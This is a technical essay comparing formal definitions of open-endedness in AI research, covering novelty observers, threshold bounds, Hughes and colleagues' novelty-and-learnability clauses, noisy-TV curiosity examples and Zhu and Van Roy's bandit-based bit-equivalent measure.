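A gallery visitor might sort paintings into portraits, landscapes, still lifes and everything else, and call a painting new only if it is the first of its class. This visitor sees at most four novelty events, even if the gallery shows infinitely many different paintings. Likewise, the odd-or-even observer of the counter has two classes and so sees at most two novelty events.

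An observer may also have infinitely many classes, as the digit-count observer does. Novelty can then continue forever, but only if the process keeps reaching new classes. For example, if the digit-count observer counted only the digits before the decimal point, a process that produced only different fractions between 1 and 2 might never give it a second novelty event.

The exact-match observer puts every distinct token in a class of its own. For this observer, the converse does hold if only finitely many tokens appear in any finite time. By any time t, the process has produced only finitely many tokens, but it produces infinitely many distinct tokens altogether, so at least one has yet to appear. That token is new to this observer when it first appears, so there is a novelty event after every time t.

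The condition is necessary. A process could produce every whole number at once in its first moment and then produce the number 1 forever. It would have infinitely many distinct tokens but only one novelty event. The condition is still needed if the process can produce only one token at a time. Such a process could produce the number 1 after half an hour, 2 after three quarters of an hour, 3 after seven eighths, and so on, halving the wait each time. It would produce all the whole numbers within the first hour and could then repeat old ones forever. If a process takes numbered steps and produces one token at each, the condition holds automatically.

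Sigaud and colleagues do not discuss the converse, but it is easy to assume it when applying their growing-curve test for learning agents. The test is sound if the curve counts only goals that the observer calls new, but not if it counts every goal that differs at all from the others. They do note that someone has to mark the goals as novel. Suppose a robot sets itself target speeds of 5.1, 5.01, 5.001 kilometres per hour and so on. The number of different goals would rise steadily, but an observer who distinguished only walking from running would see nothing new after the first.

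### Threshold observers need more than distinct tokens

The phrase "different enough" suggests that the observer requires a minimum distance between tokens. A threshold observer calls a token new only if it lies at least a fixed positive distance from every earlier token. This observer always satisfies the difference premise, because a repeated token lies at distance zero from its first appearance. For threshold observers, a stronger result holds than the one Sigaud and colleagues prove.

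Suppose the tokens are numbers from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.1. Any two tokens that the observer calls new lie at least 0.1 apart, since the observer compared the later one with the earlier one. If there are k new tokens, sorted by size, the k − 1 gaps between them are each at least 0.1 wide and together fit into a length of 1. So k − 1 is at most 10, and k is at most 11. A process reaches this maximum by producing 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, in any order. After that, no number from 0 to 1 can be new to this observer, although infinitely many have yet to appear.

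The number of novelty events can be much smaller than the maximum, depending on the order in which the tokens arrive. If a process moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, every token after the first is too close to the one before it, so only the first is new. The process could continue to a million in the same steps, and this observer would never see anything new again. An observer who compared each token only with those it had already called new would also count 0.1, 0.2 and so on as new. Both observers can see at most 11 novelty events between 0 and 1.

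The order in which outputs are compared also affects real measurements. The usual test of whether two crystals match allows small differences in atomic positions, so one crystal can match a second, and the second a third, without the first matching the third. Negishi and colleagues shuffled 10,000 crystals from one generative model five times and counted the unique ones after each shuffle. The counts ranged from 9,940 to 9,947.

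### Speeds that approach a maximum

An example from Sigaud and colleagues shows how much the threshold matters. A robot sets itself higher and higher target speeds, which approach the highest speed it can reach. They call this a challenging open-ended learning problem.

If the highest speed is 100 kilometres per hour and each target halves the remaining gap, the targets are 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and so on. No two are the same, so the process is open-ended for the exact-match observer. An observer with a threshold of 1 kilometre per hour calls only the first six new. The seventh target, about 99.2, is too close to the sixth, about 98.4, and every later target is even closer to the one before it.

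An observer with a threshold a thousand times finer, one metre per hour, sees only 16 novelty events instead of 6. Each target halves the gap, so ten more targets shrink it about a thousandfold.

A different choice of targets could produce more novelty events, but only up to a limit. With a threshold of 1 kilometre per hour, a sequence of speeds between 0 and 100 kilometres per hour can contain at most 101 novelty events, and with a threshold of 1 metre per hour, at most 100,001. In another of Sigaud and colleagues' examples, goals are drawn at random from a continuous space. The exact-match observer would almost certainly find every draw new, but a threshold observer would find only finitely many new if the space were a bounded interval, like this range of speeds.

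Sigaud and colleagues concede that the speed example, like counting, satisfies only naive observers. The threshold result shows that it fails for many more observers than this concession suggests. A threshold of a billionth of a kilometre per hour is hardly a strong notion of novelty, yet the process is not open-ended for an observer with that threshold. The example works only for an observer who can distinguish speeds that are arbitrarily close together.

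### More dimensions, and embeddings

The argument for the interval extends to tokens described by several numbers, such as a position in a room or an embedding. Suppose n numbers describe each token, and all the tokens lie within distance 1 of some central point. If the threshold is ε, the observer can call at most

(1 + 2/ε)ⁿ

tokens new. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, gives this bound, and *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) proves a similar one by comparing volumes. Draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each token that the observer has called new. These tokens lie at least ε apart, so the balls do not overlap. They also all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + ε/2. In n dimensions, the volume of a ball grows with the nth power of its radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + ε/2)/(ε/2))ⁿ small ones, which is the bound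 above.

The interval from 0 to 1 is a simple check on the formula. Its radius is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.1 is 0.2 times the radius. The formula gives 1 + 2/0.2 = 11, as before.

So if a process is open-ended for a threshold observer, and a fixed-length list of numbers describes each token, the tokens must eventually leave every bounded region. Infinitely many distinct tokens are not enough, because they could all lie within one bounded region. The counter meets the requirement because its numbers grow without limit and each is 1 away from its nearest neighbour.

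The result fails if the number of dimensions is unlimited. Suppose each token is an endless row of switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The first token has only the first switch on, the second has only the second on, and so on. Every token is at distance 1 from the row with all switches off, so the tokens stay in a bounded region. But any two tokens are about 1.41 apart, so an observer with a threshold of 1 will always find the next one new. The result also fails if the threshold keeps shrinking. On the interval from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.05 allows 21 novelty events and a threshold of 0.01 allows 101, so an observer who keeps lowering the threshold may never run out of new tokens.

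Embeddings usually have a fixed number of dimensions, and many programs scale them so that each lies at distance 1 from the origin. *ATLAS* (Yazdani, Omidvar and colleagues, 2026) does this with embeddings of algorithms written by a language model, and removes any algorithm that is too similar to another. For a threshold observer who relies on embeddings with both properties, no process can be open-ended. This holds whether the tokens are algorithms, novels or descriptions of living species, because the limit comes from the space in which the observer compares them.

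The limit can be extremely large, however. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) compares programs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. It gives 0.95 as an example threshold, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.32 for embeddings of length 1. If each embedding had only two numbers, it would be a point on a circle, and at most 19 points could lie at least that far apart. The formula gives a limit of 53 in this case, so it can overestimate the true maximum. If each embedding had 1,000 numbers, the formula would give a limit with 865 digits. No real process could come near such a number, so the result rules out endless novelty but can't be used to predict when novelty would run out in practice.

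This limit does not apply to ShinkaEvolve, because it does not rely on a similarity threshold alone. When a program's embedding is too similar to an earlier one's, a language model judges whether the two programs are meaningfully different, so programs with nearly identical embeddings can both count as new. The system also compares each program only with those in an archive of fixed size. A program that has dropped out of the archive could reappear and count as new, just as A does for the observer who remembers only B and C.

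## Requiring novelty to be learnable

A counter that outputs 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is open-ended for the exact-match observer. Critics can object that a definition that a counter satisfies leaves out whatever makes evolution or a child's development worth studying. Sigaud and colleagues anticipate this objection and suggest two remedies that researchers can combine.

### Demanding observers and new spaces of goals

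One remedy is to choose a more demanding observer, who requires a token to be "substantially new" or "interestingly new". Sigaud and colleagues do not define either phrase, and even a demanding observer can keep finding new tokens forever. Suppose an observer calls a number new only if it is a prime that has not appeared before. This observer rejects most of what the counter produces, but there are infinitely many primes, so the counter is still open-ended.

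The other remedy is to change the tokens, so that new spaces of goals keep appearing as well as new goals. Sigaud and colleagues call such a problem second-order, and they call a problem first-order if all its goals come from a single space.

The idea comes from research on automated discovery. *Hierarchically Organized Latent Modules for Exploratory Search in Morphogenetic Systems* (2020) studies programs that search for varied patterns in simulated worlds, such as a continuous version of the Game of Life. A program that describes every pattern with one fixed set of measurements can find only the variety that those measurements capture. The paper therefore proposes an outer loop that learns new ways of describing patterns and an inner loop that searches for patterns that differ as much as possible under each description. *Meta-Diversity Search in Complex Systems, A Recipe for Artificial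 Open-Endedness?* (2023) applies the same idea to a system meant to produce endless surprises in the video game Minecraft.

New spaces can be as trivial as new goals. For example, the goals in the first space could be to count up to some number in ones, those in the second to count in twos, those in the third to count in threes, and so on. Every space is new to the exact-match observer and contains infinitely many goals, but the result is no more interesting than the counter. Adding a third level, with new kinds of spaces, wouldn't solve the problem, because those kinds could be just as trivial. We therefore still have to specify what a demanding observer should require.

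### Prediction as the test of novelty

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues propose that the observer try to predict the process's tokens. They call the process a system and its tokens artifacts. The observer has a statistical model, which it can update as it sees more tokens. After seeing the first t tokens, the observer uses the model to predict a later token, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad the prediction is. Because the process may be random, the definition uses the expected loss E[ℓ(t, T)], the average over many identical copies of the process.

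A process is novel for the observer if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In other words, if the observer stopped learning at any point, there would always be a token further ahead that was harder to predict. A process is learnable if

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability means that seeing more tokens always improves the prediction of every later token. The process is open-ended for the observer if it is both novel and learnable.

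The novelty clause freezes the model at time t, even though the observer is supposed to learn. Hughes and colleagues compare it to "potential surprise", a concept from economics. People measure it by asking how surprised they would be by an event if they still saw the world as they do now. The paper's own example is a research student who follows another lab's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict, quantum mechanics harder, and modern particle physics harder still. The papers are learnable if reading the earlier ones helps the student predict the later ones.

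The observer's interests are built into the loss, so the definition has no separate condition for interest. For example, a student who does not care about fonts can use a loss that ignores them.

Suppose an observer who has watched the counter up to time t guesses that every later number will equal the last one seen. If the loss is the distance between the guess and the actual number, the loss for the number at time T is T − t.

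| Numbers seen so far | Loss on the 2nd | Loss on the 3rd | Loss on the 4th | Loss on the 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 1 |

The counter is novel because the losses increase along every row, and learnable because they decrease down every column. It is therefore open-ended for this observer, even under the stricter definition. It fails to be open-ended only for a better observer, such as one who notices that each number is one more than the last. That observer predicts every number perfectly, so all the losses are zero and the counter is not novel.

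The robot that sets itself target speeds of 50, 75, 87.5 kilometres per hour and so on, always halving the gap to 100, also counts as open-ended for an observer who predicts that every future target will equal the last one seen. Later targets lie further from that guess, and each new target brings the guess closer to all the remaining ones. The increases in loss become tiny, but the novelty clause sets no minimum. Both of Sigaud and colleagues' trivial examples therefore meet the new definition for an observer who never looks for a rule. The learnability requirement excludes them only if the observer is good at learning.

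### Noisy televisions and unfamiliar aircraft

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows only random static to illustrate how their definition can exclude noise. To the exact-match observer, almost every frame would be new for as long as anyone could watch. But an observer who predicts can learn how often each kind of dot appears. They argue that once the observer's model has the right probabilities, the static is no longer novel, because the only remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

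The formal novelty clause is stricter than this description suggests. Every frame of static is drawn from the same probability distribution. If the observer makes the same prediction for all later frames, the expected loss is the same for each, even when the prediction is poor. Static therefore fails the novelty clause from the beginning. It also fails the learnability clause once the observer's model is exactly right, because the expected loss can then fall no further.

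Suppose someone with a remote control keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise. The observer may be surprised at every change, but earlier channels give no information about the next one. Watching for longer does not in general help the observer predict what follows the next change, so the process is not learnable. Whether it is novel depends on what the average covers. If the average includes the random choice of channels, and every choice follows the same probabilities, then all frames after the next change may have the same expected loss, in which case the process is not novel either. If someone fixed the order of the channels in advance, later ones could be harder and harder to predict, and the process could be novel.

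The television example comes from research on curiosity, in which programmers reward an agent for finding things it cannot yet predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Even an agent with a perfect model of this world would keep making prediction errors at the television and collecting reward for them. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes this as confusing uncertainty that comes from ignorance, which shrinks with more data, with uncertainty that comes from chance, which does not.

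Requiring novelty to be learnable predates the 2024 definition. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the first proposed solution to 1991 work by Schmidhuber, which counted something as interesting only if prediction errors on it fell over time. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) scores single works in a similar way, by subtracting an observer's loss after studying a work from its loss before. A work therefore scores well if it is unfamiliar at first but quick to learn. Hughes and colleagues instead require that studying earlier tokens helps the observer predict later ones. A collection of unrelated puzzles, each easy to learn once seen, could score well on the 2026 measure without being learnable in their sense.

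Noise makes improvement hard to measure. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared several rewards in a world with some random cells. An agent rewarded for prediction error alone failed completely. An agent rewarded for the drop in error after each update did better, but its final average error was 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. With only one sample from a random cell, a chance drop in error can look like learning. The 2024 definition avoids this problem in theory because it uses expected losses. Hughes and colleagues note that in practice people can only estimate an expected loss, and they suggest subtracting an estimate of the part due to chance.

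They also imagine a system that designs aircraft, watched by three observers. A mouse might find the designs novel but cannot grasp the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them novel and can learn from them. A superintelligent alien who already knows a lot about aerospace could understand every design but might find none of them novel. The system is open-ended only for the student, because the mouse's losses do not decrease down the columns of the table and the alien's do not keep increasing along the rows.

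The designs may be difficult for the mouse without being random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, separate from what remains random to that observer. By such a measure, the same designs could contain a lot of structure for the student and very little for the mouse.

Hughes and colleagues also apply the definition to real systems. They count POET, which generates environments and trains agents to solve them, as open-ended for a human observer. Random mutation makes the environments novel, but each mutation is small enough that past environments still help the observer predict new ones. POET would stop producing novelty once its agents could solve every terrain it can generate. They argue that the foundation models of 2024 (large models trained on broad but fixed collections of data) are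 not open-ended for any observer who can model the training data, because such an observer would find no more novelty in the output than someone who has learned the statistics of static finds in static. They admit that this argument is weakened because companies retrain the models on new data and because a model's output also depends on the text that users give it.

### Whether infinitely many distinct tokens still follow

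The original proof started from an observer's judgments of individual tokens. Hughes and colleagues compare expected losses instead, so reaching the same conclusion requires a new argument.

If the process is deterministic and the observer makes the same prediction for all later tokens, the novelty clause alone still implies infinitely many distinct outputs. If the model is frozen at any time t, the clause implies that every later token is eventually followed by one with a higher loss. This gives an infinite sequence of tokens with increasing losses. Identical tokens would have the same loss because the prediction doesn't change, so the tokens in the sequence are all distinct.

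It does need the prediction to stay the same. Suppose a process produces only the token A, forever. An odd observer always gives A a probability of 1/2 for the next step, 1/4 for the one after, 1/8 for the one after that, and so on. Forecasters often measure loss in bits as −log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened, so halving p adds one bit. This observer's loss on token T after seeing t tokens is therefore T − t bits, as in the table for the counter. Both clauses hold even though the process produces only one distinct token.

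The argument also fails if the outputs are random, even if the prediction never changes. Suppose that from step 2 onwards a process produces either A or B. The probability of A is 1 − 1/T at an even step T and 1/T at an odd step T. An observer that never learns gives A a probability of 0.8 at every step, so its loss is 0.32 bits on each A and 2.32 bits on each B. B becomes more likely with each odd step, so the expected loss at odd steps rises from 1.66 bits at step 3 to 1.92 at step 5 and 2.30 at step 99, approaching 2.32 but never reaching it. Whichever step you pick, some later odd step has a higher expected loss, so the novelty clause holds with only two distinct tokens.

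The same happens for any fixed probability strictly between 0 and 1 except one half. If the observer assigns A a probability below one half, the expected loss rises along the even steps instead. At exactly one half, the loss is one bit on every token, so the clause is not satisfied.

An observer who never learns cannot satisfy the learnability clause, so this example doesn't settle whether the two clauses together are enough. A weather forecast shows that they are not. Suppose every day is either sunny or rainy, and each day's weather has a 10% chance of differing from the previous day's. A forecaster who knows this rule and has seen today's weather makes the best possible forecasts.

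| Days ahead | Probability of the same weather as today | Expected loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

The expected loss rises with every extra day but always stays below one bit, so the weather is novel. The weather is also learnable, because each day that passes brings any future date one day closer and so lowers the expected loss for it. Both conditions hold for every choice of dates, although the only tokens are "sunny" and "rainy". An open-ended process in Hughes and colleagues' sense therefore need not produce infinitely many distinct tokens.

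The forecaster never learns anything about how the weather works. Its losses fall only because recent weather is a better predictor than older weather. This meets the wording of the learnability clause but hardly serves its purpose.

Requiring the observer to make the same prediction for all later tokens would exclude the weather, but other processes with two tokens would still pass. Suppose a coin lands heads on toss T with probability 1/2 + 1/(2T), which gives 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 and so on. After each toss, the observer uses the next toss's probability of heads as its forecast for every remaining toss. Heads become less likely with each toss, so a forecast that favours heads is worse for later tosses, and the coin is novel. Each new forecast is closer than the old one to the true probability of every remaining toss, so the coin is also learnable.

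Hughes and colleagues describe their definition as a more precise version of the 2023 one, but the two definitions disagree about some systems. The weather and the coin are open-ended by their definition, although an observer who satisfies the difference premise can see at most two novelty events in either. Conversely, the counter is open-ended for the exact-match observer but not for a predictor who knows the rule. Neither definition implies the other, so a researcher who wants endless new tokens as well as learnable ones has to require both definitions.

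### A probabilistic clause and a version based on compression

Hughes and colleagues call their learnability clause "rather strict". It fails if any token teaches the observer nothing. For example, if the lab reprints an old paper and the student learns nothing from it, the student's expected loss on later papers stays the same, but the clause requires it to fall.

They suggest a version that they describe as weaker and more practical. For all t < t′ < T, it requires

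P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ,

where P is a probability and δ is a small number, such as 0.05. The loss on a later token may sometimes rise as the observer sees more, so long as this is unlikely. They leave open whether δ should be constant or depend on t, t′ and T, and suggest loosening the novelty clause in a similar way.

This version does not help with the reprinted paper. If the student's predictions do not change, the loss is certain to stay the same, and an equal loss counts as a failure under the formula. The version does allow rare, large increases in loss. Suppose a paper lowers the student's loss on a later paper by one bit with probability 99% but raises it by 200 bits with probability 1%. The expected loss rises by about one bit, so the original clause fails, but the probabilistic one can still hold.

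In other cases the probabilistic clause is stricter. The weather satisfies the original clause, but an updated forecast does worse than an older one whenever the weather changes between the day of the update and the target day, so that the two days differ. The probability of this is 10% if the update comes one day before the target and about 45% if it comes ten days before. With δ at 0.05, the weather is therefore no longer learnable under the probabilistic clause, which is better seen as a different requirement than as a weaker one.

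Hughes and colleagues also define open-endedness in terms of compression. The observer encodes each token as a string of zeros and ones, using what it has learned from earlier tokens. The more surprising the token, the longer its code. The process is novel if, for any fixed history, there is always a later token with a longer code. It is learnable if every longer history shortens the code of every token still to come. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that this definition is equivalent to the first under appropriate conditions.

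Requiring learnability does imply infinitely many distinct tokens. For example, the observer could encode the tenth token after seeing one token, two tokens, and so on up to nine. Learnability requires each of these nine codes to be shorter than the one before, and because codes consist of whole bits, it must be at least one bit shorter. The last code cannot be shorter than zero bits, so the first must have at least 8 bits. In general, token T needs at least T − 2 bits after one observation.

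The code used after one observation gives each distinct token a single length. A token with a 50-bit code can therefore appear at step 52 but not later. No token can recur forever, so the process must produce infinitely many distinct tokens.

This argument uses only learnability, which implies novelty, so this version doesn't need a separate novelty clause. After t observations, token T needs at least T − t − 1 bits. For any fixed t, this bound grows without limit as T increases, so there is always a later token with a longer code.

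The requirement is very hard to meet. After one observation, an observer would need at least 999,998 bits, about 125 kilobytes, to store the millionth token, and each new observation would have to reduce the number of bits needed for every later token by at least one. If an observer never needs more than a fixed number of bits to store a photograph, no series of photographs can be open-ended for that observer.

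The weather fails this test because its two tokens cannot have codes that keep getting longer, so the two versions are not equivalent for processes of this kind. If code lengths could be averages or fractions of a bit, they could match the expected losses in the weather example, and the weather would pass again. Even the stricter test allows trivial processes. An observer of the counter could encode each later number as a row of tally marks, one for each step up from the last number seen. If the last number seen were 4, the code for 10 would have six marks. The code lengths are again those in the table for the counter, so both clauses hold.

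Hughes and colleagues also allow codes that lose some detail, as long as the error stays below a fixed limit. To avoid depending on that limit, they suggest plotting how many bits a token needs at each level of permitted error. The whole curve should rise for later tokens and fall as the observer sees more. They leave the exact form of this requirement to future work.

### How later researchers used the definition

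Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) applied the definition to ROTATE, their method for training an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates, for example in Overcooked, a game in which players prepare and deliver meals together. ROTATE alternates between generating a teammate with whom the agent does badly and training the agent to do better. It measures how badly the agent does by regret, the score an ideal partner would reach with that teammate minus the agent's score. Wang and colleagues treat the agent as the observer, the teammates as tokens and the regret as the loss.

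ROTATE says that novelty holds "by construction" because each new teammate is trained to increase the agent's regret. This does not establish the novelty clause, which freezes the agent at time t and compares how well it performs across later teammates. ROTATE trains each teammate against the current agent, so the teammate designed to give the agent of time t the most trouble is the next one. If the search for that teammate succeeded perfectly, no later teammate could be harder for that frozen agent, and the clause would fail. In practice the search is imperfect and also rewards competent teammates, so a later teammate might be harder, but the method does not guarantee it.

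Wang and colleagues also measured the highest regret in each round of training, and it fell over time in most tasks. This does not refute novelty, because the novelty clause requires a fixed agent and theirs was improving between rounds. As evidence of learnability, they cite the agent's average score with a separate set of test teammates, which rose during training. This is good evidence of learning, but the learnability clause requires the agent to improve with every future teammate after every round.

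ROTATE's practical results do not depend on whether the definition applies. In 35 of 36 comparisons with rival training methods, ROTATE was more likely than its rival to score higher with a test teammate.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) restates both strict clauses and warns that, under the novelty clause, some future tokens will be less predictable whatever an observer has learned so far, so nobody can fully foresee whether the system will remain safe. The paper then extends the term "open-ended AI" to a broader class of agents, including some with long-term memory, that fall short of the definition. This makes the discussion relevant to existing systems, but the formal argument doesn't cover this broader class. Even for systems that satisfy the novelty clause, the argument doesn't show how much less predictable the future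 will be. The weather, for example, satisfies the clause even though its expected loss never reaches one bit.

Other critics find the definition too permissive. *TerraLingua* found that some groups of language-model agents produced more novel texts only because their writing was noisier. It concludes that novelty must come with persistence, long lines of descent among texts and rising complexity. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) objects that novel and learnable products may still lack value or meaning. For example, a student could learn a lot from an endless series of increasingly intricate swindles. This is a good reason not to treat open-endedness as praise, though Hughes and colleagues themselves say that a system with serious safety problems would not be beneficial.

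*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) notes that the definition describes only a system's output, and asks what happens inside a system that keeps producing such output. It calls the two approaches complementary. This seems right, because a definition that included the mechanism could not be used to test whether the mechanism works. Zhu and Van Roy object more directly that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without ever performing better.

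## Requiring novelty to improve performance

A delivery robot could perform a slightly more elaborate dance each time it hands over a parcel. The dances can be both novel and learnable, because a harder one always follows and anyone who has studied the earlier dances can predict the later ones better. But the robot doesn't deliver parcels any faster. Zhu and Van Roy's objection concerns cases like this. Sigaud and colleagues had already said that the main limitation of their own definition is that it doesn't require performance to improve.

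Zhu and Van Roy replace the observer's verdict with reward, a number that measures how well an action turned out. Rising reward alone is not enough to make an environment open-ended. Suppose an agent may name any whole number and receives that number as its reward. It can earn more every day by counting, without having to learn anything. Zhu and Van Roy ask how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep reaching rewards that require more and more knowledge.

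### Bandit problems

Their definition covers only bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different average payouts and can learn about them only by playing. As Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, playing the machine that has paid best so far earns more now, but trying the others may reveal a better one. A website that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor faces the same problem, with clicks as the reward.

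In their example, a gambler has won 600 of 1,000 plays on machine 1, 400 of 1,000 on machine 2, and 2 of 5 on machine 3. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record will probably stay with machine 1 forever. But machine 3 may be better, since five plays are too few to estimate its odds well.

Thompson sampling, first proposed in 1933 for medical trials, uses randomness to deal with this. Before each play, the gambler draws a plausible win rate for each machine at random, based on the results so far, and plays the machine with the highest draw. Each machine is therefore played with the probability that it is the best one, given the results. In the example, the gambler plays machine 1 about 82% of the time, machine 3 about 18%, and machine 2 almost never.

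A bandit has a set of actions and an unknown parameter θ, which determines the average reward of each action. The agent's actions don't change θ, so the average reward of an action stays the same however often the agent takes it.

### Measuring useful knowledge

The definition relies on mutual information, which measures how much learning one unknown quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Don't Believe Everything You Hear; Preserving Relevant Information by Discarding Social Information* (Salge and Polani, 2014) gives the example of a treasure hidden in one of ten places. Before anyone looks, the uncertainty about its location, or entropy, is log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. Looking in one place removes about 0.47 bits on average, because the searcher will most likely find that place empty and still have nine left.

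The mutual information between the parameter θ and an action A is

I(θ; A) = H(A) − H(A | θ).

H(A) is the entropy of the action for someone who does not know θ, and H(A | θ) is the entropy that remains for someone who does. If a searcher picks a place at random, knowing where the treasure is does not help predict the choice, so the mutual information is zero. If the searcher always goes to the treasure, its location determines the choice, and the mutual information is the full 3.32 bits.

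The bit-equivalent of a reward ρ is the least mutual information that is enough to earn it:

B_ρ = the smallest I(θ; A) over all ways of choosing A with an expected reward of at least ρ.

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, since there may be no smallest value.) If the treasure is worth 1 and an empty place is worth 0, the bit-equivalents are as follows.

| Expected reward | Bit-equivalent |
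|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.74 bits |
| 0.9 | 2.54 bits |
| 1 | 3.32 bits |

The formula for the bit-equivalent predates Zhu and Van Roy, who present the concept as new. Salge and Polani give the same formula for "relevant information", a notion they trace to work by Polani and colleagues in 2001 and 2006. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) defines a closely related quantity, the least information needed to keep the loss of reward below a given limit. Zhu and Van Roy's contribution is to track the bit-equivalent over time.

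If ρ₁, ρ₂, … are an agent's expected rewards at each step, its average bit-equivalent up to time T is

B̄(T) = (B_ρ₁ + B_ρ₂ + … + B_ρT) / T.

An environment is open-ended if, for some agent and some constant c > 0, B̄(T) is at least cT for all large T. This means the knowledge that the agent's rewards require must grow at least in proportion to time. Zhu and Van Roy use natural logarithms, so they measure information in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

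### Infinitely many actions are necessary but not enough

If an environment has K actions, no agent's average bit-equivalent can ever exceed log K. The proof takes one line:

I(θ; A) ≤ H(A) ≤ log K.

The first inequality holds because H(A | θ) cannot be negative. The second holds because a choice among K options has its maximum entropy, log K, when all are equally likely. Every reward an agent can reach therefore has a bit-equivalent of at most log K, and so does the average. With a million actions, the limit is about 13.8 nats, or 20 bits.

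An open-ended environment must therefore have infinitely many actions. The same argument applies to an agent that has infinitely many actions available but only ever uses K of them. If we treat actions as tokens, this resembles the theorem that endless novelty requires infinitely many distinct tokens, but the reason here is that a finite list of actions limits how much knowledge an agent can use.

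The limit holds even if the agent learns an infinite amount of information. Suppose each machine always pays its own fixed amount between 0 and 1. A single play reveals that amount to infinitely many decimal places, but the agent only needs to know which of the K machines pays the most, and almost all of the decimals are useless for that.

Infinitely many actions are not enough. Suppose there are infinitely many slot machines whose average payouts are drawn independently from the same distribution, so playing one machine reveals nothing about any other. Zhu and Van Roy prove that the average bit-equivalent is then at most log T nats after T plays. All untried machines look alike, so we can number them in the order the agent first plays them. After T plays, the agent has tried at most T machines. It can do no better than play the best of these, and log T nats are enough to identify it. The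 limit is 6.9 nats after a thousand plays and only 13.8 after a million.

An agent in this hall may still improve forever. If the machines' average payouts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best of a thousand machines pays about 3.2 on average and the best of a million about 4.9, with no upper limit. Sigaud and colleagues would accept a learning agent whose count of new goals grew only logarithmically. Zhu and Van Roy's definition requires improvement at a linear rate, so a science in which every discovery took ten times as much work as the last would probably fail it. They do not argue that slower growth is uninteresting, and the choice of a linear rate seems partly conventional.

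Actions can also be related in a way that leaves too little to learn. In a linear bandit with d dimensions, d unknown numbers determine the reward of every action. For example, a paint maker can mix five pigments in infinitely many proportions, where each gram of a given pigment adds a fixed amount to the price. With normally distributed noise, the total information an agent can gather grows only like d log T, and the average bit-equivalent cannot exceed that total.

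### The insatiable linear bandit

Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that satisfies their definition, the insatiable linear bandit. It is like an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. At every step, the agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values plus random noise. The values are drawn independently from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on.

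An agent that knew the values of the first m switches would turn on only the good ones and earn about 0.083m on average. Knowledge accumulates in this environment because a good switch remains useful in every later combination, whereas in the hall of slot machines, an agent that discovers a better machine has no more use for the old one.

In this environment, the agent always needs knowledge to earn reward. If it turns on x switches on average, their negative mean lowers its expected reward by x. Zhu and Van Roy show that I nats of information can raise it by at most √(2Ix), so the expected reward is at most −x + √(2Ix). This bound is largest when x = I/2, where it equals I/2, so each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats.

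Ordinary Thompson sampling fails here. The agent draws a plausible value for every switch, and about 16% of the untried ones get a positive value. Since infinitely many are untried, the best action for this draw is to turn on infinitely many switches, which the rules forbid. Limiting the agent to a very large number of switches doesn't help. Among 1,000 untried switches, it would turn on about 159, and each would reduce its reward by 1 on average. As the limit rises, the expected reward falls towards minus infinity.

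Restricting the agent to the first M switches, for some fixed M, avoids these losses. But M switches have only 2ᴹ combinations, so the average bit-equivalent cannot exceed M log 2, however long the agent runs. With ten switches, the limit is about 6.9 nats.

Zhu and Van Roy solve this by letting the number of switches grow. They divide time into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In an epoch of n steps, the agent applies Thompson sampling to the first αn switches, where α is a small constant. In short epochs, it uses just one switch. The proof that this works has four steps.

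1. An agent that already knew these switches would earn about 0.083αn per step, or 0.083αn² over the epoch.
2. The agent loses some of this reward while it learns. A bound from *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) splits the loss into an initial cost of exploring every switch, which is roughly proportional to α²n², and a later cost that grows more slowly than n².
3. If α is small enough, α² is much smaller than α, so the agent keeps most of the reward. Its total reward after T steps then grows in proportion to T².
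4. Each unit of reward requires at least two nats, so the average bit-equivalent is at least 2/T times the total reward. It therefore grows in proportion to T.

As written, the proof requires α to be below about 1 in 18,000, so the agent would consider only about 50 switches in an epoch of a million steps. A faster schedule might also work, but Zhu and Van Roy prove a matching upper limit, so no agent can exceed linear growth.

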